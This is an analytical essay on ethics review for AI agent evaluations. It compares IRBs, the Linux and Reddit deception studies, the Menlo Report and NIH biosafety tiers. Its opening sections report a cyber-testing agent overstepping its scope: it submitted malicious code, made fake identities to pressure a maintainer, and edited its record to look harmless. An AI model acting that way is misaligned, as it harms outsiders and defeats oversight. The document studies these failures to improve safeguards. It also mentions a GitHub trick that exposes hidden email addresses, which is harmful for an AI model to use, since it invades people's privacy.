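In the worst episode, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the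 care of people who had not heard of the experiment.

AISI was studying the agent, so the maintainer probably would not have counted as a human subject under the American definition, which does not bind AISI. The maintainer's experience resembled that of the Linux developers to whom researchers once deliberately sent flawed patches, except that nobody at AISI had planned the contact with the maintainer.

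The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's.

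Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports, citing the institute's technical report, that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its scope. The error is only part of the explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the necessary instructions.

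The institute acknowledged that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. It already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, in which agents had the most dangerous skills and the fewest safeguards.

Prior review was well suited to catching this. The protocol would have shown that the agents had open internet access, that filters were off, and that there were no rules for what agents could do online. That would have been enough for a reviewer to ask why the agents needed the whole internet to download tools, even without finding a hidden fault or predicting the fake identities. A list of approved download sites would have met that need, though it would have made the test less like a real attack.

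A single approval at the start would not have been enough, because an approval given for an older model might still have been in force in July. The approval would need to name the models it covers and lapse when testers substitute a new one. Anthropic later built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within its scope and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures do not predict what happens in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that models with similar hacking skills can differ greatly in how readily they take harmful actions.

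Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks where it earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Employees found the other version much more usable, and its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic now says that leaving out this training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Reviewers at AISI would have needed Anthropic's help to know this, since they could not work it out from the model's name or its hacking scores. A board could ask the developer about any known weaknesses in how the model handles boundaries, although Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious this weakness was.

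AISI's own investigators reached similar conclusions about the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigation included 100 varied scenarios to test whether a model would attack outsiders while working on an assigned challenge. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too, so replacing one model would not make open internet access safe. In its post about the investigation, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

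### Why the two rates cannot be compared

The published figures give very different rates per run:

| | Anthropic, July review | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| What counted | Break-ins at outside organisations | Unsanctioned actions against outsiders, including failed attempts |
| Runs counted | 6 | 10 |
| Rate | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,501 | 8.2%, or about 1 in 12 |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher mainly because the two organizations counted different kinds of runs, so the gap doesn't measure the relative danger of their tests. Anthropic's total comes from a broad search through many evaluations, most of which went as planned, while AISI's comes from the single evaluation in which it had found a problem. AISI's rate would fall if it added all its uneventful cyber tests, and Anthropic's would rise, perhaps by a great deal, if it counted only runs of the challenges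 that went wrong. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search gives about 1 in 69 million, but that rate is almost useless to a reviewer because most of those transcripts had little to do with hacking.

The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts. AISI's figures include the malicious code that the maintainer rejected, but Anthropic's July total would have excluded a similar failure. AISI could search its 122 runs with both automated scans and expert reading, whereas Anthropic had to search far more material and is known to have missed an incident the first time.

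The rate of unsanctioned actions in AISI's evaluation varied widely between models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, too few to show that any of them was safe.

Some of the runs were also not independent. One AISI agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where Opus 4.7 found accounts at the real company that other AI agents had probably created. One agent's escape can therefore make later escapes easier. Before using either rate to judge a new protocol, a board would need figures for the protocol's model, task and network settings,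 and would need to know whether agents in different runs could find each other's work.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic responded with a set of practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company follows them internally too. By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. They should verify this isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and stop and report it if the model succeeds.

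Testers must also confirm that each challenge is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere. They need to keep checking during the run, because an initial check would not have prevented the incidents in which the target disappeared partway through. One agent broke its own target, and another lost its target to an automatic shutdown.

Every prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, but its effect may fade. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays. With three turns between the reminder and the step, it stopped in only 40%. In a run of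 nearly 2,000 actions, most steps come long after the opening instructions, so a written scope cannot replace a closed network.

The last practice is live monitoring of the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. A monitor that has been given the test's scope must alert a person and end the run if the agent goes beyond it. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop such behaviour. This comes close to prior review, because someone outside the testing team examines the plan and Anthropic can refuse access to the model. But Anthropic has an interest in getting the test done, and nobody represents the people whose systems an agent might reach.

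AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening network controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, supported the work. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which was previously the default in cyber tests. The rule will work best if someone outside the evaluation team judges the justification, since the team is likely to value realism most.

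Configuration errors will probably still happen under these rules, and the listed checks would not catch all of them. If a setup error gave an agent more access at the start than the testers intended, the network would be easier to attack and the result would overstate the agent's ability. Checking that the task was solvable would not expose the error, because extra access only makes a task easier to solve. Testers would have to list the access the agent was supposed to have and compare it with what the running system gave it. The same comparison, extended to network connections, could have found the open route in Irregular's environments before the first run.

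## Experiments on people who did not know: Linux, Reddit and AI Village

Nobody at Anthropic or AISI planned for agents to deal with outsiders. In three earlier studies, the researchers either planned such contact or set a goal that agents could hardly pursue without it. The University of Minnesota's IRB reviewed a study of Linux developers only after the experiment was over. A University of Zurich committee reviewed the plan for a study of Reddit users in advance but had no power to stop the study. AI Village, a public experiment in which agents emailed strangers, did not need anyone's approval.

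### Flawed patches for Linux

Anyone can send Linux developers a proposed change, called a patch, and maintainers review it before it goes into the kernel, the core of the operating system. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers. They used what they called hypocrite commits, small patches that each fix a minor problem while introducing a hard-to-spot bug.

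The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later put together a timeline, which Cook (2021), who spoke for the board, discussed on the kernel mailing list. It lists five patches sent under false identities between 4 and 21 August. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference that had accepted Wu and Lu's paper, went through all five. According to IEEE S&P (2021), one had nothing to do with the study and went out from the same address by accident. Another was a valid fix, which the maintainers accepted. The other three contained bugs. Maintainers turned them down, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. (The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) has all four of the study's patches stopping at review, which does not fit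 the committee's account of the valid one.)

No ethics board had examined the plan. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. Two of the conference's reviewers voted to accept the paper and two voted weakly to accept it, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody took it up.

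Objections came in November 2020, when the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. In a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories complained that the researchers had experimented on developers with no sign of IRB approval. They also warned that automated tools copy patches from the main kernel into other versions, so a flawed patch could spread to places that its later correction never reached.

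The conference's chairs asked the authors to consult their IRB only at that point. The IRB decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so fell outside its jurisdiction. The conference kept the paper. The chairs have since called their request a mistake, because a researcher should get such a ruling before the experiment starts.

An IRB's authority depends on whether researchers gather information about living individuals. Lu's group said it was studying the patching process, a description that treats the maintainers who read and answered the emails as just part of that process. That reading is strained, because the experiment measured how those people responded to a deception, but the conference's committee argued about the same question at length and never settled it. After reading the IRB documents, the committee did find that the researchers had given the board too little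 detail about the experiment, so the board's ruling is weak evidence of what a well-informed board would have decided.

Readers argued about this in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. One thought it absurd to call a bad patch an experiment on humans, since anyone who posted a provocative comment to watch the reaction would also need an ethics committee. One of the letter's signatories answered that wasting people's time is a harm too, and that a research group cannot decide on its own whether its deception is acceptable. The sceptic has a point about trivial contact, but the signatory's answer holds for a study that depends on deceiving people who maintain critical software.

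In the same discussion, the sceptic noted that employers send staff fake phishing emails without warning them. Another reader replied that someone senior approves those tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. Wu and Lu could have sought a similar arrangement, in which a few project leaders agreed to the test, kept it from the other maintainers and made sure that no flawed patch went through. The conference's committee suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project instead, and thought it would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm.

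### The ban and its cost

The affair became a crisis in April 2021 over five patches that the same group had sent the kernel developers for a different project. The university later described the patches as well-meant but of poor quality, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, treated them as another attempt at deception. On 21 April, in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) proposed undoing 190 earlier patches from the university. He also told other maintainers to reject anything from its email addresses unless the sender could prove that it was a valid fix. Viro (2021), a fellow maintainer, called that instruction "nonsense" because the university is much bigger than one research group. Also on 21 April, the heads of the computer science department, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), confirmed the ban in *Statement from CS&E on Linux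 Kernel research* and suspended the research.

Kernel developers then had to check years of the university's work. They re-reviewed 435 changes, found 349 of them correct and identified 39 that needed fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches and thanked more than 80 developers for their help, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reports. The three flawed patches had taken little of anyone's time in 2020. Nearly all the work came later, because maintainers could no longer assume that patches from Minnesota were submitted in good faith. An ethics reviewer who asked only whether bad code might reach users would have missed this burden on maintainers.

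The conference reopened its own inquiry, which involved more than 170 recorded exchanges between committee members. They criticised the deception, the failure to tell the maintainers about it afterwards and the risk of adding bugs to critical software. They also found the paper's description of its experiments ambiguous and in places misleading. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction.

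The Linux kernel now has *Researcher Guidelines* that welcome research on public code and public messages but make research on developers "distinctly opt-in". By joining the project, developers agree to receive contributions made in good faith, not deliberately flawed patches. The AISI agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code broke the same expectation of good faith.

Such rules can make review quick. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) presents a tool that looks for errors in how the kernel coordinates simultaneous tasks. The researchers sent the developers fixes for 32 of the problems it found and reported whether the developers accepted them. Their ethics committee waived review because the researchers would not deceive anyone. Both studies involved sending patches to the same community and reporting the response, and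 a short question about deception was enough to distinguish them.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

The University of Zurich did have a committee read the plan for its Reddit experiment in advance. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds on contentious topics. Their accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and some posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

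Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, but iAfrica reports that the researchers told the AI models users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. A committee that checked the prompts against the protocol would have caught this contradiction.

In a draft of their findings, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. They also reported that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written. This second result was part of the case for secrecy, because users who knew about the experiment would have been looking for AI comments.

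The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokesperson told 404 Media. The committee's assessments are recommendations and are not legally binding. The spokesperson told The Washington Post (2025) that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out a project and publishing its results.

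The forum banned AI-generated comments, so a study that followed the third recommendation could not have gone ahead in this form. The committee had in effect described a reason to refuse the study, but it left the decision to the researchers, who went ahead. In a statement quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the topic's importance to society justified it. The group also quotes the moderators, who complained that the researchers changed strategy partway through without consulting the committee. If that is true, proper oversight would have required both binding approval at the start and a duty to return to the committee when the plan changed.

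The forum's moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study but confirmed that the lead researcher had received a warning. A day later, a university official said that its ethics committees would adopt a stricter review process, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Closer scrutiny would not have changed much in this case, because the committee had already found the main problems but lacked the authority to make the researchers follow its advice.

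A board with that authority would have had to decide whether the study could go ahead without consent. In a Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, describes taking part in research as a service that people provide, so researchers must tell them about the risks even when these are low. American rules, which did not apply in Zurich, are a little more permissive, since a board can sometimes waive consent when the risk is minimal. AI comments that made ordinary arguments about, say, tax policy might have counted as minimal risk. It is much harder to call the risk minimal when an AI claims to have survived rape while talking to someone who may really have survived it. The board could have approved a study without the invented biographies, and it could have asked the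 moderators to announce that some comments over the coming months would come from AI, without saying which ones.

### Unwanted kindness from AI Village

The AI Village researchers were studying the agents, not the people the agents contacted. Sage, an American nonprofit, started the project in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. It has changed the goal many times since, and the public can watch the agents work. Willison, who reconstructed what happened that Christmas, found that the goal at the time was "Do random acts of kindness."

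The agents mostly took this as a reason to send thank-you emails to well-known people in computing. According to the project's timeline (AI Digest, 2025), one agent, Claude Opus, worked out how to get their email addresses. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it. Another agent wrote to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness. The one confirmed positive reply came from someone who runs a chair-caning business, and the agents took it as a sign that they were doing well.

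Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, responded to one of the emails with a furious, obscene public post. Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agents to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." In a summary quoted by It's FOSS, AI Village put the number of unsolicited emails in the hundreds. That is hard to reconcile with a tally of 157 acts unless the agents sent many more afterwards or left some uncounted.

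Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the project. Gizmodo reports that he thought it worthwhile to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That is a fair reason to run such an experiment, and it explains why Sage gave the agents a vague goal and working email accounts, but not why the recipients had to be strangers. After the complaints, Sage instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. The agents then turned to consent-based approaches and built a prototype platform where people could opt in to receiving kindness.

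Even if federal funding had brought AI Village under the Common Rule, IRB members might have disagreed about whether Pike was a subject, since Sage was studying the agents. But the recipients' replies became part of the published record, so a board could have argued that Sage was also collecting information about the recipients.

The harm was mostly annoyance, and a full committee meeting over some thank-you notes would be hard to justify. But the contact was easy to foresee, because agents with email accounts and an instruction to be kind will probably write to somebody. A single colleague who read the goal beforehand could have asked who would receive the messages. Sage could have recruited volunteers, which is roughly what the agents later came up with, or had a person approve each email. It could also have limited the accounts to approved addresses, which would be more reliable than an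 instruction, given how quickly reminders lost their effect in Anthropic's replays.

The trick with hidden addresses deserves more attention than it got. Sage had not asked the agents to find information that people had chosen to hide. A reviewer looking only for hacking would not have worried about the agents' goal, or about the task behind the Medicare breach.

### The Menlo Report

Computer scientists have had broader guidance than the Common Rule since August 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security published *The Menlo Report*. The report applies the three Belmont principles to research on computers and networks, and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) describes how a group of computer scientists, government funders and lawyers produced the report, partly by working through past controversies. *Applying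 Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) is a companion to the report, with case studies.

The most useful idea in *The Menlo Report* for agent experiments is that people can have a claim on researchers without being research subjects. Networks connect users to many organisations, so an experiment on one system can affect people elsewhere. *The Menlo Report* calls these people secondary stakeholders, says they may have a right to autonomy, and asks researchers and ethics boards to identify them when considering consent. A reviewer who applied the report to OpenAI's July test would have had to consider companies, such as Hugging Face, whose systems the agents might reach.

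This made a practical difference in the Linux case. The conference's committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but had "no doubt" that the researchers had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. The report's requirement to minimise harm and maximise benefit also led the committee to ask whether a simulated project would have done just as well. A board could ask that of every team that wants to give agents open internet access.

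*The Menlo Report* has no committee of its own, however, and researchers often apply it to themselves. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) manipulated publicly visible metrics on live software platforms to see whether they influenced downloads. The researchers did not ask platform users or the packages' maintainers for consent, because asking everyone would have made the experiment unrealistic. Wu and Lu had given much the same reason, but the later team considered the ethics more carefully. They designed their protocol with reference to *The Menlo Report*, chose conservative settings and weighed the expected benefits against the harms. They also concede that finding no effect does not settle the objection about consent. Still, the researchers wanted the answer and decided for themselves that it was worth the intrusion. The report's principles allow for an ethics board because researchers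 are poor judges of that.

### Ethics review by conferences

Security conferences have tried to provide some outside ethical review. After the Linux affair, the IEEE symposium announced a standing ethics committee for its 2022 meeting, with members who have a background in human-subjects research. Authors and reviewers can flag a paper for the committee, which can reject it regardless of technical merit. IRB approval does not exempt a paper from this review, because IRBs may know nothing about problems such as how to disclose a software flaw.

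USENIX Security, another of the main conferences, has gone further in what it asks authors to write. For 2025, it required authors to consider ethics thoroughly and act ethically, but did not require them to follow its guidelines precisely. For the August 2026 conference, every submission must discuss research ethics in a separate appendix, and USENIX rejects papers without one before any reviewer reads them. In the final version, authors must include a stakeholder-based analysis or justify a different approach.

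USENIX's 2026 definition of a stakeholder covers people, society at large and "entities including companies", according to lecture slides that reproduce it (Li, 2026, *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*). Authors have to consider how the research procedures affected each stakeholder and how publication might affect them. The definition clearly covers a company whose servers are broken into, so USENIX requires its own authors to consider such companies, which IRB review leaves out. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives worked examples of how to identify the people and organisations concerned, and is intended for planning a study as well as documenting one. A team preparing an agent evaluation could use the method almost unchanged.

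Requirements still differ between conferences, so the same experiment can meet one conference's standard and fall short of another's. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed the calls for papers and review forms of the top four security conferences and interviewed 20 members of the field. They argue that aligning the requirements more closely would make decisions more consistent and leave researchers less uncertain about what they must do.

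A more basic problem is that conference reviewers see a paper only after the work is finished, so they can refuse to publish it but cannot protect anyone from the experiment. After running an ethics review in 2021, the programme chairs of NAACL, a conference on language technology, argued in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that review should happen as far as possible before submission, ideally while researchers are designing the study. They also argued that a programme committee is not the best group to do it, and acknowledged that getting a protocol through an IRB can take several months.

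Conference rules do have some effect before an experiment begins. Researchers who hope to publish at USENIX know they will have to account for every affected company, and some will change their plans as a result. Others will run the experiment first and look for a justification when the deadline approaches. A conference could make that harder by asking authors for a protocol and a stakeholder analysis that someone outside the team had read and dated before the first run. For an agent evaluation, the dated version should include the network settings and the prompts, so that reviewers can compare what the team planned with what the agents did.

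Even refusing publication would affect only researchers who want to publish. A company can run an evaluation for its own purposes and never submit a paper, as AI developers often do when they test models before release. When agents cause harm, other testers need to know how it happened, and a conference that rejected every paper about such incidents would discourage teams from reporting them.

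## Biosafety committees and recombinant DNA

A conference can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over. American biologists who work with recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA that often come from different organisms, usually face review earlier. Rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, assign each class of experiment a level of laboratory containment and a level of approval. Most of these rules apply whether or not the experiment has human subjects. They address what might escape from the laboratory, so they fit agent experiments more closely than the rules for IRBs do.

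### From a moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Some of these would have given bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry. Others would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and no accident had prompted it.

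About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar on the California coast in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They concluded that most of it could go ahead if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. NIH based its 1976 Guidelines on the same idea. Experiments involving drug resistance or potent toxins, two of the worries from 1974, can still fall into the tiers that need national approval.

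### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The Guidelines rate organisms and laboratories separately. In the current version, from April 2024, NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups by the harm they do to healthy adults and the treatments available. Each laboratory has one of four biosafety levels, which combine working practices, safety equipment and building design.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Usual biosafety level for adding DNA to the organism |
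|---|---|---|
| 1 | None known | 1 |
| 2 | Rarely serious, and often preventable or treatable | 2 |
| 3 | Serious or lethal, but sometimes preventable or treatable | 3 |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal, and usually without prevention or treatment | 4 (required) |

A biosafety level 1 laboratory has ordinary open benches. Level 2 adds restricted access and cabinets that catch infectious droplets. At level 3 the air flows inwards and staff enter through two sets of doors. At level 4 they wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or handle everything inside sealed cabinets.

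The risk group is only the starting point for choosing a containment level, because the danger also depends on what researchers do with the organism. Dengue viruses are in risk group 2, and researchers may grow them at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with them. Researchers can also use biological containment, choosing or engineering organisms that survive or spread poorly outside the laboratory. NIH estimates that this can reduce the chance of spread by many orders of magnitude.

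### The six tiers

The investigator proposes a containment level, and an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the university or company makes its own assessment. The approval an experiment needs depends on which section of the Guidelines covers it.

| Section | Typical experiment | Needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control | Approval from the NIH Director, after public comment, and from the IBC |
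| III-B | Copying genes for the most potent toxins | Approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC |
| III-C | Putting recombinant genetic material into people | IBC approval, along with any other approvals the trial needs |
| III-D | Most work that modifies pathogens | IBC approval |
| III-E | Low-risk work that no other section covers | Nothing, but the IBC must receive notice when the work starts |
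| III-F | Exempt work | Nothing |

If a team inserts a gene from one harmless bacterium into another, the experiment falls under III-E. The team can work at level 1 and file its registration document on the day it begins. If the host is a well-studied laboratory species such as *Bacillus subtilis*, the work may be exempt, unless the team grows more than 10 litres of it.

If the gene comes from a risk group 3 pathogen, the experiment falls under Section III-D unless an exemption applies. It then normally requires biosafety level 2 containment, and the team must wait for approval from its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) before starting. The registration document must give the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host, how the gene will be put into the host, any foreign protein the team will try to produce, and the containment. The committee can lower the containment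 to level 1 if it thinks this gene is safe enough.

If the gene codes for botulinum toxin, the team also needs NIH approval. Section III-B covers toxins that kill half of test animals at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. NIH's Office of Science Policy consults outside experts and sets the containment requirements itself.

To reach III-A, the team would also have to use a different host. It might make a disease-causing bacterium resistant to the main drug doctors use against it. If the bacterium is not known to acquire that resistance naturally, and the change could make the disease harder to control, NIH must publish the proposal for at least 15 days of comment before the Director decides. The bench work might be much the same in all four versions, which differ only in the gene and the host. The team knows both before it starts.

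Review rules need a default for experiments that are hard to classify. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of their category to register the experiment. The Guidelines are less clear about experiments that nobody foresaw. Section III-E covers whatever the other sections leave out, which would let the work start with only a notice. But another rule bars an IBC from authorising an experiment that the Guidelines do not explicitly cover until NIH has set its containment. The second rule is the better default for a new technology because nobody has yet assessed the risk.

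### Who sits on an IBC

An IBC has at least five members, who must together have the expertise to judge the research and any risk to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, whereas an IRB needs only one such member. NIH requires these two to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and environmental protection. They might be local health officials or people active in environmental causes. The rule exists because a leak could harm the laboratory's neighbours, who have no say in the research and are not its subjects.

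Members cannot take part in approving a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in. Institutions with level 3 or 4 laboratories must also put a biological safety officer on the committee, and the officer's duties include inspecting the laboratories. The two outsiders can still be a minority, so their influence depends on whether the other members listen to them.

### How the rules loosened

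NIH gradually eased its restrictions on cloning particular fragments of the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects livestock, but not the whole virus. It first allowed researchers to clone the virus only at the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, a federal laboratory on an island off Long Island. It later let certain clones of segments of the virus go to Genentech, a company near San Francisco, for work at level 1 in a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. When another company, Molecular Genetics, wanted clones of this kind, NIH made approval depend on a review of tests of whether they were infectious.

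National review has also shrunk. Under the NIH (1998) Guidelines, top-tier experiments needed review by a national advisory committee as well as approval from the Director and the IBC. The current Guidelines no longer require the committee's review. An experiment can also skip the full process if NIH staff find it equivalent to one the Director has already approved. For gene therapy trials, NIH proposed ending some IBC duties, such as reading consent forms, because the Food and Drug Administration or an IRB already did this work.

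A new technique can still bring new requirements, as gene drives did. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so an escaped organism could spread it through a wild population. NIH now requires gene drive research to take place at containment level 2 or above (NIH, 2024). It proposed the changes in August 2023 and they took effect nearly 14 months later, at the end of September 2024, a period in which AI developers can release several new models.

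### Uneven committees and private laboratories

The United States had 1,362 registered institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) in September 2019, according to *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019), which proposes a committee for AI based mainly on the IBC. With so many local committees, practice varies. The University of Mississippi requires IBC approval even for experiments that the NIH Guidelines exempt, while researchers elsewhere could begin the same work without telling their committee.

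That difference concerns how strict the committees are, and there is less evidence about how well they judge risk. Until June 2025, institutions had to release their committees' minutes only on request, so outsiders could not easily compare committees. NIH now wants to make its templates for minutes and incident reports compulsory, citing consistency and the quality of information (NIH, 2026). This suggests that current records are uneven, though a badly written record does not prove that a committee made a bad decision.

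An institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines in all such research, whoever pays for it. If it doesn't, it can lose that funding or have to get NIH's approval before every project. The Common Rule is narrower and does not cover an institution's privately funded studies. A company without NIH support for recombinant DNA research can generally choose whether to follow the Guidelines. NIH encourages companies to do so and offers them a looser rule on conflicts of interest, under which biosafety committee members employed by the company may vote on a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on it.

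Separate federal regulations on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins do bind companies. But Lingenfelter (2026) notes in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that the standard manual on biosafety levels is only advisory, and asks whether comparable risks receive comparable oversight wherever the work takes place. For much recombinant DNA research they do not, because the same experiment can need approval at a university but not at a company.

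### NIH's modernisation effort

NIH began an effort to modernise biosafety oversight in September 2025, but most of the changes are still proposals (NIH, 2025). The main change in force came slightly earlier and requires institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The draft policy that would replace the Guidelines appeared in August 2026 in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), and the comment period ended on 19 October. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. It would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, and would apply to all biomedical research with such hazards at any institution that receives NIH money. It would drop genetically modified plants, a subject on which microbiologists had disagreed in NIH's *ASM 2nd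 Meeting Summary* (2026), some of them warning of a gap in review. Companies without NIH funding would remain outside, though NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply. (Work that makes pathogens more dangerous comes under a separate policy, which includes federal funding bans.)

The draft has three tiers of approval: by NIH and the IBC together, by the IBC alone, or by one or more IBC members acting for the committee. The current rules do not allow the third. Delegating review this way would save meetings, but the draft would be stricter about some work. A team creating modified mice at level 1 can now begin when it notifies the IBC, but under the draft it would have to wait for a member's approval.

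NIH's draft would also give IBCs more power to lower containment. *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (NIH, 2026) listed approval by NIH or by the IBC among the options for moving work from level 2 to level 1, and the draft leaves that decision to the IBC. For organisms in risk groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the first request and publish its decision, and IBCs could then approve the same reduction themselves. Approvals would last at most three years, and any change that might affect safety would require a new review sooner.

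The draft would make the reporting rules stricter. Institutions now have 30 days to report most significant problems, though some exposures require an immediate report. They would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, the duty would cover equipment failures that might have released something, even if backup systems worked. Institutions would have to publish all incident reports, including those on lesser incidents that do not go to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new data centre, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or a release.

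### What would work for software

The tiers sort experiments by facts the team knows in advance. An agent evaluation's protocol contains similar facts, such as which model it uses, what the agent can reach and which safeguards are off. A rule based on these facts could have put AISI's July evaluation in a higher tier solely because it had open internet access. Rating the organism separately from the laboratory is also useful for AI experiments, since the same model may need tight containment in a hacking test and much less in an arithmetic test.

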